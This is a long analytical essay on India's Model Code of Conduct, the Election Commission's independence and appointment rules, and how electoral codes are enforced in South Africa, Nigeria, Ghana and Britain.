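
When Basistha and colleagues left out terms that ended in early elections, the rise in sanctioned roads grew to about 2.2, or 46 per cent of the average. The abstract of the published article, *Elections and Rural Road Construction* (Basistha, Dhillon and Roy Chaudhuri, 2026), reports the same general pattern but gives no figure. King's College London's *Is there a link between political cycles and road building?* (2025) puts the fourth-year rise at about 40 per cent, between the working paper's two estimates.

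Approvals peaked in the fourth year, not the fifth, and first-time legislators did not show a different pattern from experienced ones, which suggests that the increase did not come from new legislators learning how the programme worked. Politicians also seem to have favoured quick projects. Road contracts from the final year of a term allowed about 19 fewer days (5.5 per cent) for construction than those from the first year. The cycle was stronger in places with more illiterate voters, which Basistha and colleagues interpret as politicians trying to look competent to people who had little other information about them. They found no sign that the extra roads were worse, later or more expensive, and no evidence that the pre-election rise helped legislators win re-election.

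Construction time alone could produce this pattern. The average contract allowed 336 days and the average road finished 258 days late, so a road took about 594 days, or 1.6 years, to build. A politician who wanted a road finished by election day would have to get it approved by the fourth year even if the Model Code did not exist. The pattern is also what one would expect if politicians had approved new projects before the Model Code could stop them. The University of Warwick's *Do elections affect infrastructure projects?* (2024) presents the study as an investigation of whether governments can get round pre-election rules, but the data do not establish that they did.

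The timing also fits the Model Code badly in one respect. The ban on new approvals covers only the last weeks of a term, so a politician trying to avoid it could wait until well into the fifth year. A rush caused mainly by the ban should appear just before the election is announced, but the study's yearly totals are too coarse to show one, as are Kapur and Vaishnav's monthly figures on public projects.

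A better test would be to count approvals by day and look for a jump before the announcement followed by a sharp drop. Comparing the counts with those for the same weeks in years without an election would allow for seasonal work and the end of the financial year. If projects that take a few weeks showed the same jump as roads that take 19 months, construction time could not explain the jump. Nobody seems to have run this test for India.

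### How long voters remember

How much a short code period can prevent depends partly on how fast voters forget. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a cash payment in the last week before an election is worth 10 to the party in power, and that its effect fades by 4 per cent a week. A payment made seven weeks earlier would still be worth about 7.5, so the Model Code would remove only a quarter of the gain. If the effect faded by 20 per cent a week, the early payment would be worth about 2.1, and the Model Code would remove almost four-fifths of the gain.

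A short ban works best against favours that depend on timing, such as a payment to counter a rival's promise or a grant that rescues a struggling candidate in the final fortnight. It does little about a finished road, which voters use every day, and it can't erase expectations that a government created earlier. In Bihar, a woman who ran a tailoring business from home told Deccan Herald that she had received her 10,000 rupees and would open a new shop once she got the larger sum, which she hoped would come after the election. The opposition had promised women 2,500 rupees a month, but only the government could pay part of what it promised before the vote.

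Some national parties told the Commission in 1996 that they wanted the Model Code to begin at least three months before an election. At the slower rate of forgetting, a payment 13 weeks before the vote would still be worth about 5.9, so starting the code then would remove only about two-fifths of the gain. The longer period would also delay more roads and grants unrelated to the campaign, and would give ministers a reason to finish their favours in the fourth month before the vote.

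## Independence of the enforcer

The Commission chooses the day the Model Code takes effect, and the national government has always had the main say in who sits on the Commission. Suppose the chance of escalation (e in the first section's formula) is fairly high for a state minister but close to zero for the prime minister. The Model Code would then constrain the state minister but hardly constrain the prime minister, who is best placed to abuse an election.

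The rules meant to protect the enforcer's independence are easy to check, although independence itself cannot be observed directly. Most of these rules are in an Act of Parliament, which The Gazette of India published as *The Chief Election Commissioner and Other Election Commissioners* (2023).

| Question | Current rule | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the three members? | The President, on the advice of the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and a minister whom the prime minister picks | The government has two of the three votes |
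| Who can remove them? | Parliament can remove the chief by the procedure for Supreme Court judges; the other two can go only if the chief recommends it | The two junior members have less protection |
| How do they decide? | Unanimously if possible, otherwise by majority | Two members can always overrule the third |
| Who pays them? | The state, at a Supreme Court judge's salary | Parliament still votes on the Commission's budget |
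| What can they hope for afterwards? | No second term, but a junior member can become chief | Nothing bars them from later government jobs |

India's chief election commissioner can be removed only in the same way as a Supreme Court judge, which takes a special majority in both houses of Parliament. A junior commissioner can be removed if the chief recommends it and the government agrees. In January 2009 the chief, N. Gopalaswami, recommended removing his colleague Navin Chawla, whom he accused of favouring the Congress party. The Congress-led government refused, and Chawla became chief that April.

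A government could also put pressure on the Commission through its budget. Joseph warned in *Anoop Baranwal* that withholding money could force even a defiant Commission to give in. The Commission had asked, most recently in 2012 and 2016, for its expenses to be charged directly to the national treasury, without a yearly vote. The judges could only urge the government to consider this, and the 2023 Act does not provide for it. No government is known to have cut the Commission's funding over the Model Code.

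Short terms may matter more in practice. The law has long set a term of six years or until a member turns 65, whichever comes first, so a government can shorten the term by choosing someone older. According to dates in Joseph's judgment, all six members who joined between January 2000 and April 2009 served more than five years, but none of the nine who joined between 2010 and 2021 had served that long or was due to. Five people became chief between January 2015 and December 2018. A member who arrives at 61 has little time to build authority and will soon be thinking about the next job, although someone at the end of a career may also have less to fear.

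Some former commissioners have gone on to attractive jobs. M. S. Gill, Chief Election Commissioner from 1996 to 2001, later sat in Parliament for the Congress and became a minister in its government. Arun Goel resigned from the Commission in March 2024, and the national government later made him ambassador to Croatia. Neither appointment proves that he did anyone a favour while in office. But serving commissioners can see that governments reward some of their predecessors, and the 2023 Act does nothing to discourage them from hoping for the same.

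### From one member to three

For almost forty years the Chief Election Commissioner was the Commission's only member. On 16 October 1989, shortly before a general election, the Congress government appointed two more. The government that replaced it abolished both posts on 1 January 1990. One of the two appointees, S. S. Dhanoa, challenged this in the Supreme Court and lost, because the judges held that abolishing a post is different from removing the person who holds it. The 2023 Act still lets the President, who acts on the government's advice, set the number of junior members. A government could therefore weaken a majority it dislikes by adding members.

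The lasting change came on 1 October 1993, sixty days after Seshan suspended every election in the country over the police dispute. An ordinance, a temporary law the government issues while Parliament is not sitting, gave the other commissioners nearly the same pay and terms as the chief and introduced majority voting. Gill and G. V. G. Krishnamurthy joined the commission the same day. The timing strongly suggests that the government wanted to restrain Seshan.

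There was also a respectable argument for the ordinance. In Dhanoa's case the Supreme Court had said that more than one person should run a body that has vast powers and answers to no one, though it conceded that a single person may sometimes withstand pressure that a group would not. Seshan challenged the ordinance, and in 1995 the Court ruled against him, holding that a chairman presides over colleagues but does not command them.

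If each of three members would vote to punish a prime minister with probability p, independently of the others, a majority would do so with probability 3p² − 2p³. This is higher than the probability for a single member only when p is greater than one half.

| Chance that one member would act | Chance that a majority of three would act |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 |

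Enlargement therefore makes a bold Commission slightly bolder and a timid one more timid. It also protects the country from a single reckless chief, which was a reasonable worry in 1993. Real commissioners influence one another, and the same government may have chosen all of them, so their votes are not independent. If all three always voted alike, the extra members would have no effect.

### *Anoop Baranwal* and the Act that followed

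The Constitution leaves the appointment of commissioners to the President, "subject to the provisions of any law" that Parliament makes. Parliament made no such law for more than seventy years, so in practice the prime minister chose them. Anoop Baranwal asked the Supreme Court in January 2015 to require an independent selection process, and other petitioners joined later.

The government filled a vacant seat on the Commission while the hearings were under way. The seat had been empty since 15 May 2022, and a request for an independent panel to fill it was pending when the judges held a hearing on 17 November. The next day, officials drew up a list of four names, the law minister recommended Goel, and the prime minister agreed. That same day, Goel applied for early retirement from the civil service, the government waived his three months' notice, and the President appointed him. Joseph wrote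 that the judges were "a little mystified" as to how Goel had known to apply for retirement that day. The other three candidates had all retired in 2020 and would have had less than three years on the Commission, so only Goel could serve close to a full term.

The government's lawyers replied that choosing election commissioners was a job for the executive and that its choices had not damaged free and fair elections. They added that senior civil servants were ideally suited because they had helped to run elections throughout their careers. On 2 March 2023, five judges ruled against the government. Justice Joseph reasoned that a person who feels indebted to whoever appointed them should have no place in running elections. The judges required the President to appoint commissioners on the advice of the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and the Chief Justice of India until Parliament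 passed a law.

That panel never chose anyone, because no seat fell vacant while it existed. The government introduced its own bill in the upper house on 10 August 2023, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Chief Election Commissioner and Other Election Commissioners* (2023), and it became law on 28 December. The Act replaced the Chief Justice on the selection panel with a cabinet minister. The law minister and two senior officials prepare a list of five names, but the panel may choose someone not on it. The leader of the opposition can object but can't block an appointment.

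The new panel first met on 14 March 2024 to fill two seats on the Commission, two days before it announced the general election. The opposition's member on the panel, Adhir Ranjan Chowdhury, complained that he had received the shortlist only minutes before the meeting. In February 2025 Rahul Gandhi, now leader of the opposition, dissented from the choice of Gyanesh Kumar as the Commission's new chief. By then the panel had chosen all three members of the Commission.

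With a judge on the panel, the prime minister would have to persuade at least one person outside the government, which might rule out the most partisan candidates before anyone proposed them. This would not guarantee better choices, since a chief justice might usually defer to the prime minister.

The legal dispute is over the closing words of the 2023 judgment. If the Chief Justice's role was meant to last only until Parliament legislated, Parliament has now done so and was free to choose another panel. The challengers answer that the Constitution itself requires an independent Commission, so a law that gives the government control over appointments is invalid however Parliament passed it. According to Datta (2026), in *Dr. Jaya Thakur vs Union Of India*, the Attorney General first defended the Act on its merits. Later in the hearings, which ran from 6 May to 30 July 2026, he argued that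 the case needed at least five judges rather than two.

The two judges split on that request on 23 September, with Justice Dipankar Datta refusing it and Justice Satish Chandra Sharma granting it (Mohanty, 2026, *SC delivers split verdict on plea seeking Constitution Bench reference*). In a provisional view of the Act, Datta also thought that nobody could expect a minister to defy the prime minister who had nominated him (Choudhury, *Supreme Court constitutes 5-judge Constitution Bench to decide validity of Election Commissioner*).

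The challengers then asked the Court to withdraw the split verdict because Sharma's son represents the Commission before the Madhya Pradesh High Court. On 20 November the Chief Justice's bench told them to raise this with the five judges due to hear the case, according to Mohanty (2026), in *SC declines urgent listing of plea seeking recall of split verdict*. The hearing is due to begin on 8 December 2026, and the 2023 Act applies until the five judges rule.

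### The complaints against Modi in 2019

The Commission's hardest cases are complaints against the prime minister. During the 2019 general election the Congress accused Modi and Amit Shah, then the BJP's president, of hate speech and of using the armed forces for propaganda. The Commission had told parties in March to keep the armed forces out of their campaigns. At one rally, Modi asked first-time voters whether they could dedicate their vote to the airmen who had carried out a strike in Pakistan that February. The Congress went to the Supreme Court, which gave the Commission until 6 May to decide all the complaints.

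The Commission cleared six of Modi's speeches and a television interview. Ashok Lavasa, one of the two junior members, dissented on four of the speeches and one by Shah, according to The Hindu's *EC's clean chit to PM came amid dissent* (2019). His colleagues, Sunil Arora and Sushil Chandra, outvoted him each time. ThePrint's *Tax scrutiny, model code dissent, taking on BJP leaders* counts three dissents in five decisions on Modi. The two counts are hard to reconcile because the Commission did not publish the dissents.

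Lavasa also wanted a harsher response to a less powerful politician, the BJP leader Gulab Chand Kataria. The Commission censured Kataria on 24 April. Lavasa had reportedly recommended a police case and a 72-hour campaign ban, and later asked Arora why the order did not record his recommendation.

Lavasa then stayed away from meetings, writing that his presence was "irrelevant and meaningless" while the orders left out his dissent, according to ThePrint's *Left 'irrelevant, meaningless', dissenting EC Ashok Lavasa boycotts poll panel meets*. Later in May, the other two commissioners voted to keep dissents on the Model Code in internal files. An official said the Commission published dissents only when it acted like a court, as in disputes over party symbols. Firstpost defended the decision as the Commission's long-standing convention. ThePrint reported that the Commission refused a request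 for the dissents under India's freedom of information law, citing an exemption that covers people's safety and confidential sources.

The convention may well be old, but it weakens publicity as a sanction. A published, reasoned opinion by one commissioner that the prime minister had broken the rules would have done Modi some harm even though the majority cleared him, and would have obliged the majority to answer the argument in public.

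### What followed for Lavasa

Within months of the election, the Income Tax Department sent notices to Lavasa's wife, Novel, about her tax returns and to his sister about a house. It also inspected the accounts of a food company where his son was a director. ThePrint reported that Lavasa's troubles with the government began only during the election. It quoted an unnamed civil servant as saying that Lavasa had previously worked fairly well with governments of different parties.

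The tax department has often said that it selects many returns for scrutiny at random, according to Scroll. Lavasa's wife, Novel, said she was cooperating. The three inquiries into the family were not all separate events, which makes their number less suspicious. Lavasa's sister had bought the house from him and his wife. The stated price was 18.6 million rupees, and the department's estimate was 72 million. An inspector who looked into one party to that sale would naturally look into the other.

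Lavasa's phone number was also on a leaked list of more than 50,000 numbers. The Wire reported that he was selected as a potential surveillance target only weeks after his dissents. Being on the list does not prove that his phone was hacked.

In August 2020 Lavasa resigned to become a vice-president of the Asian Development Bank. The Hindu noted that he had been in line to become chief election commissioner when Arora retired in April 2021. Chandra, who had voted to clear Modi, got the post instead.

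No document links any of these events to the dissents, and Lavasa may simply have preferred the bank. But even without proof, the next commissioner who thinks of dissenting will remember that the one member who voted against the prime minister had tax inspectors looking into his family and never became chief. The 2023 Act bars lawsuits and prosecutions against commissioners over what they do in office, but it would not protect their relatives from a tax inquiry.

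### Notices without names

On 21 April 2024, at a rally in Rajasthan, Modi said the Congress would hand people's wealth to "infiltrators" and to those with more children. Many listeners took him to mean Muslims. The Congress complained about the speech, and the BJP complained about Rahul Gandhi, accusing him of dividing the country over language and making false claims about poverty.

Four days after Modi's speech, the Commission sent notices to the presidents of the two parties, J. P. Nadda of the BJP and Mallikarjun Kharge of the Congress. The notices named neither Modi nor Gandhi, although the attached complaints did. The Commission reasoned that parties are mainly responsible for the leading campaigners they nominate. It added that speeches by people in high positions have more serious consequences, which seems to be a reason to deal with those people directly.

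The Commission wrote to both presidents again on 22 May and rejected their defences. It told the BJP to stop its campaigners from speaking along communal lines, and the Congress to stop claiming that the Constitution might be abolished. It also told both parties to keep the armed forces out of their campaigns. By then 31 days had passed since the speech in Rajasthan, and five of the seven rounds of voting were over. The Commission did not censure or ban anyone. The day before, it had banned Abhijit Gangopadhyay, a BJP candidate, five days after a complaint about remarks that insulted one person.

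At a press conference on 3 June, Rajiv Kumar, then the chief election commissioner, said the Commission had deliberately left the top two people in each party alone and had dealt with the party presidents equally. This defence answers the charge of favouring the BJP over the Congress, but it implies that rank affected the outcome. Showing the same restraint to both sides also affects them differently when one of the leaders runs the government and the alleged offences differ in gravity.

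### Is there a pattern by party?

The Commission has punished members of the ruling party. Four of the eight campaign bans from 2014, 2019 and 2024 described in earlier sections were on BJP politicians, including a chief minister and a national minister in 2019. In January 2020, during the Delhi state election, the Commission also banned Anurag Thakur, a junior minister in Modi's government, for 72 hours after he led a crowd in a chant about shooting traitors. These cases make it unlikely that the BJP as a whole was immune.

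They fit better with the idea that only politicians near the top are protected. But the evidence for this idea covers very few people, because only one person at a time is prime minister and the Commission's decisions on Modi come from two elections.

The state elections of 2025 provide examples for both sides. In Delhi that January, Arvind Kejriwal, leader of the Aam Aadmi Party, accused the BJP government of neighbouring Haryana of poisoning the river that supplies the capital. The Commission demanded evidence within about a day and soon wrote to him again. Kejriwal replied by accusing Rajiv Kumar, without offering proof, of wanting a job after retirement. The Commission acted much faster than it had over Modi's speech, which took it a month, but a false alarm about drinking water could cause panic within hours, so speed was easier to justify.

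In Bihar that autumn, the Commission let the state's cash payments to women continue, which helped the BJP and its ally Nitish Kumar. But the authorities opened a police case against Lalan Singh, a national minister from Nitish Kumar's party, over a video in which he seemed to tell supporters to keep opponents at home on polling day.

The main dispute in 2026 was over transfers of officers in West Bengal and Tamil Nadu, where opponents of the BJP were in office when that spring's elections began. Assam voted in the same season under a BJP government, so it offers a useful comparison. If the Commission removed far more officers in the first two states than in Assam, relative to the number of complaints and the level of violence, that would be evidence of bias. The number of transfers alone would not show bias, because West Bengal has a long record of violent elections.

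There appears to be no systematic count of sanctions by party. The Commission sorted its 2024 figures by who complained, although who was accused matters more. A proper count would list every complaint against a named politician, with their party and rank, how long the Commission took to respond, and the outcome. Readers who did not know who the speaker was would then grade the seriousness of each speech from a transcript with the names removed. If a prime minister's speeches drew milder and slower responses than equally serious speeches by candidates, rank would be the likely reason. The Commission has most of this information and could publish it.

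### Why the 1990s were different

The obvious explanation for the strict enforcement of the 1990s is Seshan himself. The rival explanation is political fragmentation, because governments after 1989 would have struggled to find the votes to remove a chief or cut the Commission's powers. On this account, almost any determined chief could have done what Seshan did, though not as early as 1975.

Formal independence explains little of the change. The prime minister chose the chief before, during and after Seshan's term. The rules on removing a chief also stayed the same, and the one major change in this period, majority voting, reduced the chief's power. An interim order of the Supreme Court left Seshan in overall control of the Commission until the Court ruled in 1995, so his colleagues could outvote him only in his last year and a half. Even after they gained that power, Prime Minister Rao cancelled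 his ceremony in Amethi before the 1996 election. That is one case, but it suggests that enforcement did not depend on Seshan's sole control.

Fragmentation is a better explanation, because the Commission stayed assertive after Seshan left. In 2002 it refused to hold an early election in Gujarat that the state's BJP government wanted, while a BJP-led coalition governed nationally. Fragmentation also fits the Commission's caution in 2019 and early 2024, when the BJP had a majority of its own. But weak governments still had some power over the Commission. Rao's government lacked a secure majority in October 1993 but still added two members to the Commission.

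The best evidence that character matters comes from 2019. Lavasa and Chandra, the two junior members, had the same formal protections, served under the same powerful government and considered the same speeches, but they disagreed about several of them. Neither the law nor the party system can explain that difference. But Lavasa's two colleagues outvoted him, so his independence changed none of the outcomes, whereas Seshan could decide alone for most of his term.

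The 2024 election offers a possible test of the fragmentation explanation. The BJP fell to 240 of the 543 elected seats in the lower house and has needed allies since then, so the explanation predicts a bolder Commission. Bihar's payments seem to count against it, but the party that benefited most there was one of the allies the government needed. The new appointment rules, which had taken effect only months before the election, push towards a less bold Commission, so a comparison of the Commission before and after June 2024 would combine both effects.

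Rajiv Kumar's tenure allows a somewhat cleaner comparison, because he was appointed under the old rules and was chief from May 2022 to February 2025. If he treated similar complaints against BJP leaders more strictly after June 2024, the government's weakness would be the more likely cause, although only a handful of state elections took place in his remaining months. The unpublished dissents would also show how often the two junior members, who have identical protections, disagreed. If the five judges put a neutral member back on the selection panel, later appointees could be compared with those the present panel chose.

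India's states could supply many more cases, because each has its own election commission for municipal and village polls. Some states have had one dominant party for years, while others change government at almost every election. If formal independence matters most, commissions should be stricter with the governing party where the rules make it harder to choose members for loyalty or to remove them, whether or not that party dominates the state. If political fragmentation matters most, a commission should become stricter under the same rules when the state's politics become competitive. If a commission's strictness changes when a new commissioner arrives, while the rules and the governing party stay the same, that would suggest that the commissioner's character matters.

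## Electoral codes in other countries

In India, one commission decides both whether a party has broken the Model Code and how to respond. South Africa leaves those decisions to judges, Ghana mostly to the parties themselves, and Britain to the prime minister. Nigeria's peace accords assign them to no one, although a committee of respected figures monitors compliance.

International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation in Stockholm that supports democracy, has compared electoral codes of conduct since the 1990s. According to the ACE Project, its definition covers rules "to which parties ideally will voluntarily agree" and which may later become law. International IDEA and the Swiss foreign ministry published a guide, *Dialogues on Voluntary Codes of Conduct for Political Parties in Elections*, in 2017. In it, Monney and Valladares Molleda (2017) distinguish voluntary codes, which bind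 only the parties that sign them and carry no penalty worse than a damaged reputation, from legal codes, which bind every party and are enforced by the police, the courts or the election authority. They argue that public exposure can deter breaches better than formal penalties where the state investigates badly or its courts are slow, but concede that some parties care little about looking ethical.

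The guide's evidence warrants some caution, because its publishers helped negotiate several of the agreements it describes. But its case studies also report failures. Nepal's code for the 2008 election had legal force, and the election commission could bar a candidate for six years or annul a win. Police and election officials still worried that enforcing it while the opposition was gaining influence could hurt their careers. In Peru in 2016, a "tribunal of honour" without legal powers declared a presidential candidate unsuitable for office over plagiarism in his doctoral thesis. But he left the race because the electoral authorities excluded him for handing out cash on the campaign trail.

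### South Africa: a code with a court behind it

South Africa's *Electoral Code of Conduct* (1998) is a schedule to the *Electoral Act, 1998*, so it is part of an Act of Parliament. A party must subscribe to the Code before contesting an election. The Code binds parties from the notice calling the election until the declaration of the result, a period much like India's.

A court that finds a breach can choose from a long list of penalties:

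- a formal warning, a fine of up to 200,000 rand (about 11,000 US dollars in 2024) or the loss of the election deposit
- a ban on holding meetings, putting up posters, advertising, using public media or canvassing in a particular district
- a cut in the number of votes credited to the party
- disqualification of a candidate, or cancellation of the party's registration.

A criminal court can also impose up to ten years in prison for breaking the Code or disobeying a lawful direction of the country's electoral commission, the IEC. The IEC can bring a case but not decide it. Complaints go to a magistrate, a High Court or the Electoral Court, which is headed by a judge of the Supreme Court of Appeal. Only the Electoral Court can disqualify a candidate or deregister a party. The president appoints its members on the recommendation of a judicial commission, so no party leader picks them alone.

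In principle, this answers most of the complaints about the Model Code. The Electoral Court has decided a case against a sitting president. On 26 May 2024, three days before the national election, President Cyril Ramaphosa gave a televised address about the country's progress over the previous five years. The opposition Democratic Alliance (DA) called it a campaign speech for his party, the African National Congress (ANC), at public expense. The DA asked the court to impose the maximum fine, and at first also asked it to take away one per cent of the ANC's votes.

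In *Democratic Alliance v Ramaphosa and Others* (2024), the Electoral Court of South Africa rejected President Ramaphosa's claim that the ban on abusing "a position of power" could not cover public office. But it also held that rules with such severe penalties "must be interpreted restrictively". The judges thought a reasonable viewer would have taken the repeated "we" in Ramaphosa's speech to mean South Africans and not the ANC, which he never mentioned. The court heard the case on 25 July and dismissed it on 21 October, 148 days after the speech.

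The severity of the penalties thus helped the accused. India's Commission has been similarly reluctant to use paragraph 16A. In South Africa the reluctance comes from a legal principle, so it affects which acts count as a breach.

In March 2014, South Africa's Democratic Alliance sent a text message to nearly 1.6 million phones saying that an official report showed how President Jacob Zuma "stole your money" to build his home. The High Court allowed the message, but the Electoral Court ruled it false and ordered a retraction. In *Democratic Alliance v African National Congress and Another* (2015), the Constitutional Court overturned the Electoral Court's ruling because it found that the message was an opinion.

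In March 2024 two members of the uMkhonto weSizwe Party (MK), Visvin Reddy and Bonginkosi Khanyile, made speeches that the Electoral Court later found to contain serious threats of violence. The ANC complained to the IEC on 18 March, and the IEC's lawyers finished investigating eight days later. The IEC then waited a month before asking the court to disqualify Reddy. The judges heard the case the day before the vote and ruled five weeks after it. They fined each man 150,000 rand but suspended the fines for five years, so neither had to pay unless he offended again. Reddy was by then a member of parliament, as Seeletsa (2024) reports in *MK party's Visvin Reddy, Bonginkosi Khanyile fined R150K over election 'threats'*. The judges remarked in *Electoral Commission v Reddy and Others* (Electoral Court of South Africa, 2024) that the IEC should have sued much earlier. They based their finding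 on the Act's ban on undue influence, although the ANC had complained under the Code.

| Conduct | Election | Final ruling | Days from election to ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA text message, 20 March 2014 | 7 May 2014 | 19 January 2015 | 257 | No breach |
| Reddy and Khanyile's speeches, March 2024 | 29 May 2024 | 3 July 2024 | 35 | Suspended fines |
| Ramaphosa's address, 26 May 2024 | 29 May 2024 | 21 October 2024 | 145 | No breach |

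The Electoral Court can move much faster than this. On 15 September 2026 it heard four cases about candidate lists for that year's local elections. It decided three within minutes and the fourth by the next morning, according to an opinion article by Dhaya Pillay in allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). Most of the cases depended on whether a party had missed a deadline, which is easy to establish. The court also had to settle them before the vote, because the lists determine who can stand. Judging what a speech meant is harder, and a court is under less pressure to do it quickly.

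South Africa's code has legal force, but it does not appear to have stopped misconduct during campaigns any better than India's. India's Commission punished several politicians before the vote in 2024, while the South African cases above ended after the vote. Neither country penalised its head of government over a disputed campaign speech. The threat of prison did not keep South African campaigns orderly either. On the eve of the local elections of 4 November 2026, the IEC reported a "sharp increase" in prohibited conduct, including intimidation of its staff, according to allAfrica. The next day the national police commissioner said there were about 14 election-related investigations, which allAfrica describes as ranging from theft and intimidation to incidents over posters. These figures don't show how much worse conduct would have been without the Code, and nobody has counted breaches in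 the two countries in a comparable way.

South Africa's system has other advantages. The judges published their reasons for clearing Ramaphosa, whereas India's Commission did not publish Ashok Lavasa's dissents on Modi. The ruling in the text-message case also protected an opposition party's right to accuse a president of corruption. In India, a commission chosen by the government could have censured the party within a week without having to defend its decision in such detail.

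South African law also lets the IEC issue further codes itself, which weakens the argument that putting the Model Code into law would prevent the Commission from updating the rules. On 4 September 2026, two months before the local elections, the IEC added a code against disinformation that carries the same penalties as the main one, according to SAnews' *IEC gazettes code to tackle disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026).

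But South Africa lacks the part of India's system that seems to work best. Since 2019 the Electoral Act has forbidden the use of public funds for political campaigns, though it does not require government departments to ask the IEC before announcing a grant. A rival party has to object afterwards and prove its case in court.

### Nigeria: a pledge without sanctions

In Nigeria, more than 800 people died in violence after Muhammadu Buhari lost his third presidential election in 2011. Before the 2015 election, Buhari declared he would not accept another loss. Militants in the oil-producing Niger Delta threatened to take up arms again if the president, Goodluck Jonathan, lost.

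In January 2015 Nigeria's presidential candidates signed the Abuja Accord, in which they promised to avoid violence and religious or ethnic appeals, and to speak out against anyone who incited violence. A group of retired leaders, clerics and traditional rulers, now known as the National Peace Committee, monitored the pledge. It could approach a candidate privately within hours or criticise one in public, but it could not impose a penalty. The accord also named no one to decide whether a candidate had broken it.

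Buhari nearly stayed away from the signing because he thought the accord was a trick to make him concede a fourth time. According to Monney and Valladares Molleda's guide, Kofi Annan, the former UN secretary-general, changed Buhari's mind in a late-night meeting at a hotel. Annan argued that the accord would limit Jonathan as much as it limited Buhari, which is the kind of bargain Weingast describes. Broadcasters carried the signing live so that local candidates and party workers would see that their leaders did not want violence.

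Buhari won in March, and Jonathan called him to concede before the final result was announced. No sitting Nigerian president had lost an election before. Boko Haram, an Islamist armed group, killed 41 people at voting centres, but the mass rioting of 2011 did not recur.

The guide credits the accord with "a major impact", but it is hardly a neutral source, because its Swiss co-publisher had helped to arrange the accord through its embassy in Abuja. Annan's foundation had also helped to arrange it. The guide also gives two other explanations. People on both sides respected the head of the electoral commission, Attahiru Jega, so they mostly accepted his figures. Jonathan also seems to have realised quickly that he had lost too much support to hold on.

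Who won may matter even more. The rioters of 2011 were largely northern supporters of Buhari, and in 2015 he won, so they had no defeat to protest. The accord would have faced a much harder test if he had lost again. It may still have influenced Jonathan, who had promised on live television to respect the result and whose concession removed the other likely cause of violence. Evidence from one election isn't enough to separate these explanations.

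The next two elections, in 2019 and 2023, provide a little more evidence. Before each vote, candidates signed accords early in the campaign and again in the final days. In 2019 European Union observers estimated that election-related violence killed about 150 people, while SBM Intelligence, a Nigerian research firm, counted 626 deaths over a longer period. The defeated candidate, Atiku Abubakar, rejected the result and went to court, where he lost in October. In 2023 dozens of people died, and thugs kept some voters away from the polls in Lagos. Atiku and Peter Obi, who came second and third, both rejected the result and went to court, where they also lost in October.

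No loser has conceded as Jonathan did, and killings have continued under every accord, but neither later election set off post-election violence on the scale of 2011. The pledges may not explain why the losers went to court, since Buhari had also sued after earlier defeats. It is unclear whether a candidate who promises to accept the result and then challenges it in court has broken the promise. Under South Africa's code a judge would decide, but in Nigeria each side could claim to be keeping its word.

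### Ghana: rules the parties wrote themselves

Ghana's parties drew up codes for the elections of 2000, 2004, 2008 and 2012, each meant to fix the weaknesses of the previous one. The 2012 version came out of monthly meetings that the Institute of Economic Affairs, a research institute in Accra, held for the parties in parliament. A consultant approved by the party leaders wrote a draft, and the leaders settled the text at a weekend retreat. The institute also gave the parties some money for their work, which gave them a practical reason to keep attending.

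The 2012 code covers violence, multiple voting and the abuse of incumbency. Party leaders reviewed one another's compliance every month and reprimanded offenders in person. Regional bodies that included party representatives and officials from the electoral and civic education commissions investigated complaints and reported monthly to a national body. The national body could publicly name offenders and alert the security agencies to dangerous conduct. Monthly reviews are frequent enough to matter when the code is ready a year before the vote, but they are slow in the last week of a campaign.

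The guide's chapter on Ghana concludes that fear of public shaming makes party leaders comply and that the 2012 code did more for peace than earlier ones. But it gives no figures for breaches or reprimands, and it says that politicians sometimes ignore provisions because they are not binding. After the 2012 election, the losing New Patriotic Party challenged the result in the Supreme Court. The court ruled against the party in August 2013, and its candidate accepted the ruling. Ghana had also managed a peaceful change of government after a very close vote in 2008, so the peaceful outcome can't be entirely due to the 2012 code.

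The parties found it harder to agree on their own militias. Both the NPP and its main rival, the National Democratic Congress (NDC), had long used groups of young men, usually called vigilantes in Ghana, to guard rallies and polling stations. In 2017 members of one pro-NPP group stormed a court in Kumasi and freed colleagues who were on trial. After violence at a by-election in Accra in January 2019, President Nana Akufo-Addo told the two parties to agree to disband the groups or face legislation. Parliament made political vigilantism a crime that year, and the National Peace Council, a state mediation body, also negotiated a code that committed the parties to end their ties with such groups. The NPP signed first, and the NDC held out until 2020.

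Police attributed five deaths to violence around the election that December. Soldiers or police shot some of the victims at a counting centre in the town of Techiman, and a promise about party militias could not have prevented those deaths. The NDC refused to accept its narrow defeat and lost its challenge in the Supreme Court in March 2021. It is therefore hard to tell whether the code reduced the violence, especially since the code and the new criminal law were introduced within months of each other.

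The militia code also had a flaw that rules on posters or rallies lack. A party can deny that a gang belongs to it, so it can sign a promise to disband its militia without admitting that it has one. Its rival has the best information about such gangs but is also the least credible accuser. Monney and Valladares Molleda see a more general weakness, which is that parties that police themselves may be unwilling to criticise or punish their own side. They suggest adding outsiders, as Ghana did, where the outsiders could publicise a breach but only the police and courts could punish those responsible.

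### Britain: the prime minister as judge

Like Part VII of the Model Code, Britain's Ministerial Code binds a government without being a statute. It bars ministers from using public resources for party purposes. The prime minister issues the code, decides whether a minister has broken it and chooses the penalty, which can be an apology, a temporary loss of salary or dismissal. Since 2006 an independent adviser has investigated alleged breaches, but the prime minister appoints the adviser and need not accept the findings.

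On 23 January 2023 Rishi Sunak asked the adviser, Laurie Magnus, to investigate Nadhim Zahawi, the chairman of Sunak's Conservative Party, who had paid a penalty to the tax authority as part of a settlement. Magnus reported six days later that Zahawi had failed to be open about the tax inquiry and had seriously breached the code. Sunak dismissed Zahawi that morning.

Boris Johnson had done the opposite in 2020. That March, his government opened an inquiry into whether the home secretary, Priti Patel, had bullied civil servants. The adviser, Alex Allan, concluded that she had not met the code's standards and that her conduct had at times amounted to bullying, perhaps unintentionally. In November, Johnson ruled that she had not broken the code and kept her in office. Allan resigned the same day. A union of senior civil servants took Johnson to the High Court, which decided in December 2021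 that he had not misread the code.

The prime minister's own attitude and the clarity of the facts seem to matter more than a minister's rank. A home secretary is more senior than a party chairman, which might explain the two different outcomes, but a later case involving the deputy prime minister, Angela Rayner, counts against that. In September 2025 she referred herself to Magnus over unpaid tax on a flat, and she resigned two days later, when he found that she had breached the code. The facts in her case were easier to establish, since they concerned a tax bill and not the meaning of an angry remark.

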